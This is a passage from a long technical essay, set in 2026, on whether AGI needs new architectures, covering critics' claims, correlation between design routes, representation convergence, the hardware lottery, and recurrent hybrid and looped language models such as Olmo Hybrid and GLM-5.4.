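Marcus is half right. He has long said that capable systems would need to manipulate symbols, and the best ones now do. In a separate test that allowed it to run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver and then added modules for combat and for moving patrols. But Marcus also argued that designers would have to build in the symbolic machinery. The code-running test partly supports him, because an ordinary code interpreter is symbolic machinery. However, the symbols in the notes seem to have come from training, unless OpenAI has built something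 into Astra that it hasn't disclosed.

Hand-built symbolic systems are improving too, from a much lower level. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13 per cent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles without any neural network, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 contest, their program scored 31.5 per cent on the contest leaderboard. This beat the neural system alone, so the two approaches complement each other, but the combined score is far below what systems built around language models reached the same year.

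LeCun's claim has weakened for simple, abstract worlds. A player can't do well at ARC-AGI-3 without predicting what its actions will do, and models trained largely on text now do well at it. But the games are drawn on a small grid, and LeCun's main concern is the physical world, where the input is continuous and much of it is unpredictable. A perfect score on the games would be little evidence that a language model could run a household robot.

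Sutskever's claim has held up better, partly because it's harder to test. If models generalize poorly from their training, they should do very well on benchmarks but disappoint in ordinary work, and OpenAI's figures for its own agents fit that pattern. The simpler explanation that developers haven't yet found a way to score ordinary work during training would also fit. Sakana AI's complaint about novel situations is weaker, because the Astra result was already two weeks old when the company published it.

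### A survey and a remark

People who think a breakthrough is missing often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 475 respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would achieve AGI. The respondents were volunteers, mostly academics, so they weren't a random sample of AI researchers.

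The question's wording matters more than the sample, because respondents could have rejected scaling as "unlikely" for different reasons. Some might think AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough, while others might expect today's designs to develop gradually into AGI, but only if larger models are combined with better training methods and many modest improvements.

The survey is also old by the standards of the field. *Beyond big models*, Brodsky's article about the results, names mathematics as an area where the weaknesses of language models are especially clear. Since then, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the AAAI, told Brodsky that AGI would need neural networks combined with structured reasoning. Her view is close to Marcus's and has had the same mixed results.

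In a talk in early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said "I bet there is another new architecture to find" and predicted a gain as big as the one from LSTMs to transformers. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, takes this as an admission that AGI requires such an architecture, and contrasts it with Altman's claim 14 months earlier that OpenAI knew how to build AGI.

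The context doesn't support that reading. Altman was answering a question about which area of AI research people undervalue. In the same talk he said that students then in their second year would graduate into a world with AGI, and that models had become smart enough to help look for the new architecture. He predicted a large gain from that architecture, but he never said that AGI required it.

### Needed, or just cheaper

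Much of this dispute runs together two claims: that AGI needs a new idea, and that a new idea would make AGI cheaper. Suppose today's approach would reach AGI with an amount of computation $C^*$. An idea with a compute-equivalent gain of $g$ would lower that to

$$C_{\text{new}} = \frac{C^*}{g}$$

If developers can afford $C^*$, the idea only saves money and time. With training runs growing fivefold a year, for example, a tenfold gain would bring AGI forward by about 17 months. If $C^*$ is infinite, because no amount of computation would give today's approach the missing ability, then AGI requires the idea. If $C^*$ is finite but more than anyone could ever pay for, an idea that only lowers the cost is still necessary in practice.

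For now, lower energy use counts as a saving rather than a requirement for AGI. ARC Prize estimates that a player's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. Astra's best run through the test set cost almost $19,000, but it still finished the games. Sakana AI more or less accepts this distinction, saying that even if scale does produce AGI, "we would still want" systems as efficient as the brain.

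Better data efficiency may or may not be one of the missing breakthroughs. Under the Chinchilla law, a larger model does not reduce the extra loss from limited data. With the re-estimated constants, that loss is only about 0.02 at 36 trillion tokens, so the shortage hardly matters for general text, but it is about 1.06 at one billion tokens. Those constants describe ordinary web text, and a model can carry over a lot from other subjects, so the real penalty in a small field should be lower. Still, the records of one company or a new branch of science may never reach even a billion tokens, and spending more on computation won't create more of them. Work in such areas could require models that learn from less data.

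Whether AGI needs continual learning depends partly on the definition. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. A system could hardly meet that definition without learning after deployment. Under a definition that requires only the ability to do most intellectual tasks, a model with fixed weights might qualify if it kept good notes and its developers retrained it every few months.

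## Whether there is one route to AGI or several

The number of routes to AGI depends on how one counts them. There are hundreds if every new variant of attention is a separate route, but there may be only one if everything built from artificial neurons is the same route. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggests thinking of a family tree. Neural networks appear on it in the 1950s, multi-layer ones in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, the transformer and the large language model in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason in writing in 2024. Today's chatbots all share a very recent ancestor, and Alexander asks how far back their common ancestor with AGI would be if AGI needs a new paradigm.

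He thinks AGI will very likely use neural networks, because the brain is one, and will probably use deep learning too. As he reads the critics, LeCun expects the first AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Marcus expects it to combine deep learning with something else. A hybrid language model would branch off much later than either of those routes.

One problem with the tree is that a design can combine ideas from distant branches. The Allen Institute's hybrid takes its attention layers from the transformer, while its recurrent layers descend from the LSTM, so it has no single place on the tree. It may be more useful to ask what two designs share, because a flaw in a shared part could make both fail. Two routes are distinct to the extent that one could fail while the other succeeded. If no network trained by small, error-driven adjustments can achieve continual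 learning, then transformers, hybrids and LeCun's world models are all in trouble. If the problem is learning from text, LeCun's design is unaffected.

### Brains as evidence

At least one design that looks very different from a transformer already works. In the short essay *Superintelligence* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the brain "the one physical system already known to be capable of general intelligence". The brain is a network of neurons, but it doesn't seem to learn the way artificial networks do. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, points out that deep networks rely on global updates, in which the training procedure uses the final error to work out how to adjust every weight. The brain makes local changes that somehow add up to learning. It also runs more than 85 billion neurons on about as much power as an electric shaver.

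The brain is generally intelligent and isn't a transformer, so transformers aren't the only possible design for general intelligence. But engineers don't yet have several routes to AGI, because nobody knows how to build a brain. If the transformer's descendants reach AGI, they will be the second known design that works, after the brain.

Intelligence may have evolved in more than one way. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, look at lineages that became intelligent separately. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. The ancestors of crows split from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook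 to fetch a bucket of food.

These animals are better evidence than people are of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Even if human-level intelligence evolved on only one planet in $10^{1000}$, anyone who wondered about the odds would live on a planet where it had. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It doesn't apply to Betty, because people could have evolved and asked the question even if no crow could bend a wire.

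Octopuses, crows and people did start from the same parts, though. Their common ancestor already had neurons, and perhaps some other lucky feature that nobody has noticed. Eyes similarly evolved in many lineages and in very different forms, but all use light-sensitive proteins that were present in a common ancestor. So in AI terms, an octopus is more like a new backbone than a new paradigm.

Octopus cognition may also not scale up, just as the methods of a chess program don't extend to other kinds of thinking. No other living species has reached human level, but that isn't strong evidence against a second route, because people wiped out the other hominids and may have kept any other species from filling the same niche. The animals support the idea that several arrangements of neurons can produce learning, memory and tool use, but they are weaker evidence about general intelligence.

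### What a network can represent and what it can learn

Another argument for many routes comes from universality theorems. In 1989 George Cybenko proved one about networks with a single hidden layer. Take any continuous function $f$ on a bounded range of inputs (including its edges), and any tolerance $\varepsilon$ above zero. For some number of units $m$ and some choice of the weights $a_i$, $w_i$ and $b_i$, every input $x$ in the range satisfies

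$$\left| f(x) - \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i\,\sigma(w_i \cdot x + b_i) \right| < \varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed S-shaped function. In other words, a big enough network can imitate any such function as closely as one likes. Later theorems showed that transformers can approximate any continuous function from one sequence of fixed length to another, and that recurrent networks can carry out any computation if their numbers have unlimited precision. If general intelligence is a kind of computation, it seems that many architectures could perform it.

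But the theorems only guarantee that suitable weights exist. They don't show how to find them or ensure that their number is reasonable. A crude way to build the approximation is to divide the range of each input into ten parts and store one value for every combination. Two inputs need 100 values, but a hundred inputs need $10^{100}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

Training may not find a small network that solves a problem, even when one exists. Suppose the input is 100 random bits, and the correct answer is whether the number of ones among a secret 50 of them is odd. A network with about 50 hidden units can compute this. But a guess with 49 of the 50 secret positions right and one wrong gives the correct answer exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. Ordinary training improves a network through small gains, and here there are none until the guess is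 perfect. By contrast, treating the examples as simultaneous equations modulo 2 and solving them finds the secret positions from little more than 100 examples. Knoop's complaint about the missing learning algorithm concerns a gap of this kind.

Some routes would work in principle but need more computing power than anyone could supply. AIXI is a mathematical design for an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation, Bostrom accepts that AIXI would be superintelligent with enough computing power, but says the amount required is physically impossible. Re-running evolution on a computer is only slightly more feasible. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of nervous systems in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second, while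 the fastest supercomputer at the time managed $10^{16}$. A more efficient search could reduce the requirement by many orders of magnitude, but they couldn't tell whether by five or 25.

Almost every serious architecture, including the LSTM, is universal in some such sense, so the theorems can't separate good routes from bad ones. The good routes are the ones that need less data and computation to learn.

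### Adding up the routes

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that having several possible paths makes it more likely that one of them will succeed. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a set of discussion notes on the book, lists the paths as AI, software emulation of a scanned brain, biological enhancement of people, brain-computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. These paths differ from each other much more than any two neural networks do, and the strength of the argument depends on that difference.

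Suppose three designs each have a 30 per cent chance of reaching AGI by a certain date. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66 per cent. If the designs will either all succeed or all fail, it is 30 per cent, the same as for one design.

The truth is probably somewhere in between. Suppose all the designs need one common ingredient, such as a way to train models on work that nobody can score automatically. If the ingredient turns up with probability $q$, and each of $n$ designs then works with probability $r$, the chance of at least one success is

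$$P = q\left[1-(1-r)^n\right]$$

With $q$ at 0.5 and $r$ at 0.6, each design still has a 30 per cent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 47 per cent with three designs and just under 50 per cent with ten, because adding designs doesn't help if the ingredient is missing. If the ten designs were independent, the chance would be 97 per cent.

| Three designs at 30% each | Independent | Shared ingredient | Stand or fall together |
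|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | 66% | 47% | 30% |
| At least two work | 22% | 32% | 30% |

Correlation between designs lowers the chance of reaching AGI at all, but it raises the chance that several designs work if any does. In the cases where AGI arrives, a second design works only a third of the time if the designs are independent, but more than two-thirds of the time if they have the shared ingredient. Someone who thinks that many similar architectures would work, and who is also reassured by their number, is therefore counting the same similarity twice. A commenter on *SRG 4*, the next set of notes on Bostrom's book, similarly complained that "there aren't really many paths, and they are not independent".

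### Whether the routes converge

Networks with different designs may become more alike through training. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name compares images and texts to the shadows in Plato's allegory of the cave, which are all the prisoners see of real things.

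A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. The lists from two networks aren't directly comparable, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs end up close together. For each of $n$ items, they list its $k$ nearest neighbours in one network and its $k$ nearest in the other. If $c_i$ is the number of neighbours that appear on both lists for item $i$, the score is the share of neighbours in common:

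$$S = \frac{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n}{nk}$$

A score of 1 means the two networks agree about every neighbour. Among 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and training data, the more capable models resembled one another more than the weak ones did. Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision models' arrangement of the pictures.

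"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests that different neural networks may come to represent data in similar ways because fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, and training favours simple solutions. But the highest alignment score between a language network and a vision network was only 0.16. That is well above the 0.01 or so expected by chance, but it means the two networks shared, on average, fewer than two of each item's ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 items.

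Part of the original evidence was an artefact of size. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that some similarity measures give wide networks high scores even when their representations are unrelated. Deep networks also have an unfair advantage, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to try. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that captions no longer matched pictures, and recorded the score $\tau$ that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceeded. They then rescaled the real score $s$:

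$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30 becomes 0.14. Gröger and colleagues applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of language and vision models. The correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was scored with a common measure of overall layout, but stayed near 0.85 when it was scored by shared neighbours. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim after Aristotle.

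*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changed both the scale and the measure at once, since it set local neighbours against global distances. The paper connects all the items in each representation with the shortest possible set of links, then counts how many links two models share. This global structure converged as well, but agreement on distances was weaker at both scales. The models therefore seem to agree increasingly on how items are related, both locally and across the whole representation.

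These results are only indirect evidence about architecture. The picture-and-caption tests varied the data and the objective, but all their language and vision models were transformers. The 78 vision models are better evidence, but only about vision. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), researchers have hardly explored convergence in models that predict the results of actions, which is the kind LeCun wants. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the hypothesis to people. If brains share the same model of reality, they would be more like transformers than their wiring suggests, and whatever makes networks more alike should also make those networks more like recordings of brain activity.

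Even if convergence holds for every architecture, two networks could represent the same things as similar and still differ in how much data they needed, what they cost to run and whether they can keep learning. Huh and colleagues accept this, describing scale as "sufficient, but not necessarily efficient". For a developer with a limited budget, those differences still make the architectures separate routes to AGI.

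However, they would also be more likely to succeed or fail together. If what a network learns depends mostly on the data, most architectures should get there with enough scale, but all of them will lack whatever the data lacks. No photograph, for instance, conveys a belief in freedom of speech. Convergence therefore supports the claim that several designs could work, but makes it less likely that one would succeed where the others had failed.

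### Why one design can dominate

Huh and colleagues concede that some of the convergence may come from researchers, who like systems that resemble human reasoning and build what runs well on the chips they have. Hooker calls the second tendency the hardware lottery, in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals.

Neural networks were once at a disadvantage because ordinary processors were bad at the large matrix multiplications they need, and AI researchers' favourite programming languages, LISP and Prolog, were designed for logic. Then researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

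Chipmakers now design for the dominant architecture. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very poorly on graphics chips and other accelerators, which manufacturers have optimised for matrix multiplication. In 2020 Hooker estimated that developing a next-generation chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years, so a company would need a good reason to build one for a design that hardly anybody uses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that text diffusion, which refines a whole passage at once, could be neglected in the same way.

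The effect on a promising design is easy to calculate. A developer pays for chip time, so what counts is the compute-equivalent gain $g$ adjusted for how well each design uses the chips:

$$g_{\text{chip}} = g \times \frac{u_{\text{new}}}{u_{\text{old}}}$$

Here $u$ is the fraction of the chip's top speed that a design achieves. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a transformer but reaches only 15 per cent of top speed, while the transformer reaches 40 per cent. Then $g_{\text{chip}}$ is 0.75, and the new design costs a third more to train despite needing fewer operations.

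Switching also means rewriting software, retuning the training recipe and giving up years of experience with the old design. A 1.5-fold efficiency gain on a $1 billion training run saves about $330 million, and a company could spend much of that on the change. On a $10 billion run the saving is $3.3 billion, while the rewriting costs about the same, so that cost matters less as budgets grow. But the risk remains, because a failed run at that size would waste billions. Alexander expects leading developers to avoid that risk as long as larger language models keep improving.

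In a 2025 TED talk, which Sakana AI summarises, Llion Jones argued that the strength of the current paradigm has stifled the research freedom that produced it. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as saying that the field is in a "local minimum", where every small change makes things worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. It also quotes Sutskever's complaint that "scaling sucked out all the air in the room". Both men have companies that stand to gain if they are right, but the incentive they describe is plausible. A researcher who improves a transformer by 2 per cent can publish next month, while one who starts on a new architecture may have nothing to show for years.

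Defenders of the transformer can reply that its rivals had fair tests and lost. In 2020 OpenAI researchers compared transformers with LSTMs of the same size. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage about as well but fell behind later on, where a small fixed memory would be expected to hurt. Slow chips can't explain that pattern. In 2021 a Google team rebuilt many published modifications to the transformer and found that most made little difference. Yet the changes that helped were mostly either minor or developed in the same code the team used for its tests, so even a careful comparison may favour designs that suit the testers' tools.

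Researchers can also improve a rival's odds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to write algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which would help create a market for them. Better software for existing chips can help too. Sakana AI and Nvidia wrote code that lets graphics chips take advantage of sparse networks, in which only some of the neurons are active at a time. The code saved time, memory and energy in models with billions of parameters.

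Fair tests exist only for designs that somebody has trained at a serious size. *The Post-Transformer Era* describes results for HOPE, a Google design for continual learning, only up to about 1.3 billion parameters. The LSTM's defeat in 2020 didn't rule out recurrent networks in general. Many open-weight models have since included newer recurrent layers, nearly always alongside attention.

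## Alternatives already built at large scale: recurrent hybrids and looped models

Recurrent layers returned mainly because attention takes so much computation on long texts. An attention layer compares each token with every token before it, so a text of $n$ tokens takes about $n^2/2$ comparisons. That is half a million for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also has to keep the keys and values of the whole text in memory and reread them for each token it writes. A recurrent layer does the same amount of work for every token, however long the text.

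### A memory of fixed size

Modern recurrent layers use queries, keys and values, as attention does, but store the keys and values differently. An attention layer keeps them in a growing list, while a recurrent layer adds them all into one matrix, $S$. To store a value $v$ under a key $k$, it adds $vk^{\top}$ to $S$, and to look something up it multiplies $S$ by a query. If the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, a query that equals one of them returns exactly the value stored under that key.

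Merrill and colleagues use keys with 96 numbers in Olmo Hybrid. At most 96 such keys can be at right angles to each other, so each of the 30 heads in a recurrent layer can hold only 96 values before they start to interfere.

Gated DeltaNet, the layer they chose, makes better use of the space by clearing out old values. For each token it computes

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = S_t q_t$$

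Here $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the old memory to keep, $\beta_t$ sets how much of what is stored under the current key to erase, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $y_t$ is the output. The layer computes $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ from the current token.

In a small example, each value is one number and each key is two numbers, so the memory is a row of two numbers. It starts as (5, 3), with 5 stored under the key (1, 0) and 3 under the key (0, 1). The next token has the value 8 and the key (1, 0), and $\alpha$ is 0.9 and $\beta$ is 1.

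1. Decay: everything shrinks by a tenth, to (4.5, 2.7).
2. Erase: whatever is stored under (1, 0) goes, which leaves (0, 2.7).
3. Write: the new value goes in, which gives (8, 2.7).

Without the erase step, the first slot would hold 12.5, a useless mixture of the old and new values. But erasing doesn't increase the memory's capacity. Suppose a third value, 1, arrives under the key (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps both earlier keys. Even with no decay, the memory becomes about (4.4, −2.1). The third value reads back correctly, but the first has changed from 8 to 4.4 and the second from 2.7 to −2.1. This is why recurrent networks have trouble recalling exact passages from far back.

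In most models $\beta$ stays between 0 and 1, but Olmo Hybrid lets it approach 2, which allows a layer to swap two stored items and so follow a sequence of exchanges. For example, if the memory is (8, 2.7), the key is $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ and there is nothing to write, a $\beta$ of 1 replaces both values with their average, 5.35, while a $\beta$ of 2 swaps them, giving (2.7, 8).

Chips can also compute these layers' updates in parallel during training. Each update multiplies the memory by one matrix and adds another, and neither matrix depends on what the memory holds. A chip can therefore combine many updates before computing the starting memory. An LSTM doesn't allow this because its gates depend on its previous output.

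Mamba, another well-known family, decays and writes but has no step that erases the value under a single key. In Mamba-2, each head has one decay rate, so clearing an outdated value also fades everything else in that head. Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention has an erase step and gives each dimension of the key its own decay rate. In the example, it could let the second slot fade while leaving the first at full strength.

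### What Olmo Hybrid adds

Olmo Hybrid, which the Allen Institute described in April 2026, is the clearest public test of whether such layers improve a model. It matched the MMLU score of Olmo 3, the institute's seven-billion-parameter transformer, with 49 per cent fewer training tokens.

Its baseline was already economical. Three of every four attention layers in Olmo 3 look back only 4,096 tokens, and those are the layers that Merrill and colleagues replaced. Each needs 16 mebibytes of memory to the recurrent layer's one, so the saving was far smaller than it would have been against full attention. The benchmark results were good, though not uniformly so:

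| Test | Olmo 3, after pretraining | Hybrid, after pretraining | Olmo 3, final base model | Hybrid, final base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 54.6 | 55.1 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 30.9 | 32.4 |
| Science, multiple choice | 64.0 | 67.4 | 66.2 | 70.0 |
| General questions | 68.5 | 66.8 | 72.5 | 72.9 |
| MMLU Pro (a harder MMLU) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 37.2 | 41.7 |
| LBPP (Python problems) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.7 | 16.8 |
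| DM Math (generated problems) | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.6 | 23.4 |

After pretraining, the hybrid was behind on both coding tests, general questions and DM Math. Further training on selected data reversed or nearly closed those gaps. The remaining deficits are small enough to be noise, but the hybrid's lead on MMLU Pro is too large to be noise.

On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and use information in long inputs, the hybrid scored 85.0 at 64,000 tokens and Olmo 3 scored 70.9, but the two models were adapted to long texts in different ways. When both used YaRN, a method that stretches a model's position signals to greater lengths, the hybrid scored 76.9, six points above Olmo 3. The hybrid gained the other eight points when its position signals were removed altogether, and there is no matching figure for Olmo 3. The team suspects that this suits hybrids because recurrent layers register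 word order anyway. At 4,000 tokens, the hybrid scored about three points lower than Olmo 3 with either method.

To find out whether the advantage was specific to one pair of models, the team trained transformers, hybrids and purely recurrent models at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters, with the same data and settings. They measured each model at five amounts of training data and fitted the Chinchilla formula to the 35 results for each design. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the constant $B$, which governs the loss from limited data, was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95 per cent intervals didn't overlap. A 12 per cent difference sounds minor, but the exponent magnifies it. To shrink that part of the loss equally, the transformer needs more data by a factor of

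$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

The constants for model size and irreducible loss did not clearly differ between the two designs. When the team also let the exponents vary, the uncertainty grew so much that none of the constants clearly differed. At $10^{22}$ operations, the formula predicts a loss of 2.267 for the hybrid and 2.308 for the transformer, but the interval around that gap includes zero. The best evidence that the fits are useful is that they predicted the losses of both finished seven-billion-parameter models to within 0.3 per cent, or about 0.006, compared with an actual gap of about 0.03 between the models.

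The choice of recurrent layer mattered more than the exact proportion of attention. At around a billion parameters, hybrids with attention in half, a quarter or an eighth of their layers all beat the transformer. A quarter worked best overall, and spreading the attention layers evenly worked better than grouping them in the middle. But at that size a hybrid built with Mamba-2 did worse than the transformer, with an average error of 0.698 bits per byte of text compared with 0.682 for the transformer and 0.669 for the Gated DeltaNet hybrid.

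### Why it might learn from less data

Merrill and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in which problems each design can solve exactly with some setting of its weights. Their main example resembles the shell game, in which someone repeatedly swaps cups and the player has to say where the ball ended up. A recurrent layer can handle this by updating its memory at each swap. A transformer has the same number of layers however many swaps there are. If a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is true ($\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$), no fixed number of layers is enough for games of every length.

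Looking up one entry in a long list is the reverse case. Attention does it easily, but a recurrent network's fixed-size memory fails once the list is long enough. Ordinary code can require both abilities. A program might store five list positions in five variables, swap the variables many times, and then read the entry at the position the first variable holds. Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid can solve this problem for any number of swaps and any list length. They also prove that a recurrent network cannot, and that a transformer cannot if the conjecture holds.

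Small models trained on these tasks did roughly what the theory predicts. The transformer's accuracy fell quickly as the number of swaps grew. The recurrent network got only 68 per cent of lookups right in a list of 128 bits, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The hybrid was nearly perfect on both tasks and on their combination. Capping $\beta$ at 1, which removes the swap operation, reduced the hybrid's accuracy on the combined task with 128 swaps to 57 per cent.

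This doesn't yet explain why a hybrid should do better at multiple-choice science questions. To explain that, the team borrows a model that treats text prediction as a huge number of small tasks, a few common and most rare. An architecture that can express a task can learn a compact rule for it from relatively few examples. Otherwise it has to memorise cases, which takes more data. A more expressive architecture should therefore have a lower $B$, as the hybrid does.

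Mamba-2's poor results fit this explanation, since it can't do the hardest kind of state tracking either. But hybrids with $\beta$ capped at 1 improved with scale almost as well as the uncapped ones, and the theory suggests they shouldn't have. The authors acknowledge that some other property of Gated DeltaNet may be responsible, so the evidence for the gain in data efficiency is stronger than the evidence for its cause.

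The limits on transformers also apply only to a single pass. A reasoning model can avoid them by writing down where the ball is after each swap, which the hybrid doesn't need to do.

### Running the same layers again

Looped models deal with a different constraint. They put each token through more steps of computation without adding weights. Together AI, a company that runs and studies open models, divides the layers of such a model into three blocks: an opening block $P$ that runs once, a middle block $R$ that repeats, and a closing block $C$ that runs once. With $r$ passes through the middle,

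$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_i = R(h_{i-1}, h_0) \ \text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad y = C(h_r)$$

where $x$ is the input and $h_i$ is the list of numbers at each position after pass $i$.

An old method for finding square roots shows why repetition can be useful. To find the square root of 2, the method takes a guess $x$ and repeatedly replaces it with the average of $x$ and $2/x$. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.41422, which is within a hundred-thousandth of the true value. Each step applies the same stored rule and improves on the previous guess. Each step also uses the original number, 2, just as many looped models feed the output of the opening block back in at every pass.

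Raschka's gallery gives the layouts of four looped models from the second half of 2026:

| Model | Total parameters | Opening layers | Repeated layers | Closing layers | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4 (Z.ai) | about 750 billion | 26 | 28, twice | 24 | 106 |
| Inkling 2 Mini (Thinking Machines) | 26 billion | 6 | 12, three times | 6 | 48 |
| NVIDIA's looped model | 4 billion | 8 | 20, twice | 8 | 56 |
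| Nanbeige 4.2 | 4 billion | none | 22, twice | none | 44 |

The models differ in what they carry from one pass to the next. NVIDIA's model feeds in the opening block's output again before each pass. In Inkling 2 Mini, every pass starts from the opening block's output. The second and third passes also receive a message from the previous pass, and a gate controls the message's strength. GLM-5.4, from the Chinese company Z.ai, carries the first pass's results into the second, with the repeated layers "refining the hidden states from the previous pass" (Z.ai, quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

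Reusing weights doesn't reduce computation. Nanbeige 4.2 runs its 22 layers twice, which takes almost twice as much computation as a single pass, according to Raschka. Its developers found that two passes gave the best trade-off, since more passes barely improved the model and made training much slower. Even with two passes, the model had only about 75 per cent of a standard architecture's token efficiency.

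Looping can also increase memory use, because each pass may produce its own keys and values. GLM-5.4 largely avoids this because, on the second pass, a repeated layer attends to keys and values selected on the first pass, plus a window of 128 tokens. Raschka estimates that GLM-5.4's stored keys and values grow by 93 kibibytes per token, the same as in GLM-5.2, which has the same number of layers but no loop.

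There is some evidence that the repetition itself improves reasoning. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) compares looped models with models deepened during training by duplicating their middle layers. Both rely more on their late layers and show patterns that recur with each repetition of the block, which suggests that both gain from applying a similar computation repeatedly. Looping the middle layers of a deepened model during use, without training it to loop, as much as doubled its accuracy on some simple reasoning tasks.

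But Together AI warns that loops are hard to train. *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) notes that Z.ai itself says looped models trained from scratch tend to fall behind. Z.ai nevertheless says that GLM-5.4 is about as intelligent as models with two to three trillion parameters, roughly three to four times its size. It published no benchmark scores for the model with that claim, and the loop increases the number of layer runs by only 36 per cent. Looping also adds no weights in which to store facts, so GLM-5.4 could more plausibly match a much larger model in reasoning than in knowledge.

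In an outside test, reported in Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Mini, an open weights looped transformer* (2026), Inkling 2 Mini got the same overall score as Qwen3.8 27B, an open-weight hybrid from Alibaba, with about 2.8 times less computation. According to Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026), looping lets the model reach the right answer with fewer tokens. It wrote 38 per cent more tokens than Qwen3.8 27B in the outside test, but testing the claim would require a comparison with the same model without its loop. The saving in computation may not come from looping either. Inkling 2 Mini uses a mixture of experts, while the Qwen model runs all of its 27 billion parameters on every token, and that difference alone could account for much of the saving.

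### What developers were building in late 2026

Of the models in Raschka's gallery, 93 date from January to November 2026. A count of their layers gives this picture:

| Design | All 93 models | The 52 with at least 100 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Some recurrent layers, some attention | 24 | 14 |
| Some short convolutions, some attention | 4 | 0 |
| Attention in every layer, no loop | 61 | 37 |
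| Attention in every layer, with a loop | 4 | 1 |

A short convolution mixes each token with the few just before it. No model in the count combines a loop with recurrent layers. The count includes fine-tuned versions of other models, so it measures what developers release rather than how many independent designs exist. It also leaves out the leading closed models. News reports have described OpenAI's Astra as a looped model, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed the design.

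Moonshot's Kimi K3 and versions derived from it, including K3.1 Pro, are hybrids with 2.8 trillion parameters, the largest of the 93 models. Hybrids seem to be becoming more common. They made up eight of the 45 models from the first half of the year and 16 of the 48 since July, though at least four of those 16 are further-trained versions of other hybrids.

Of the 38 large models with attention in every layer, 30 depart from the 2017 design by restricting most of their layers to some of the earlier tokens or to compressed summaries of them. One common method uses a small scoring network to pick the 2,048 most relevant tokens, and the layer attends only to those. The other eight models have unrestricted attention in every layer, and all came out in June or earlier. Since then, every new model of at least 100 billion parameters in the gallery has used some substitute that takes less computation.

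Recurrent layers are one of several such substitutes, and they don't always save the most memory. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 has attention in all 61 layers and stores about 69 kibibytes for each token of text. Kimi K3 is almost three times as large but has only 24 attention layers and stores 27 kibibytes per token. DeepSeek V4, which has no recurrent layers, needs less than 10 because it compresses what attention stores. If saving memory were the only reason to use hybrids, more memory-efficient attention might make them unnecessary. But the Olmo Hybrid result suggests that hybrids also learn more from the same data.

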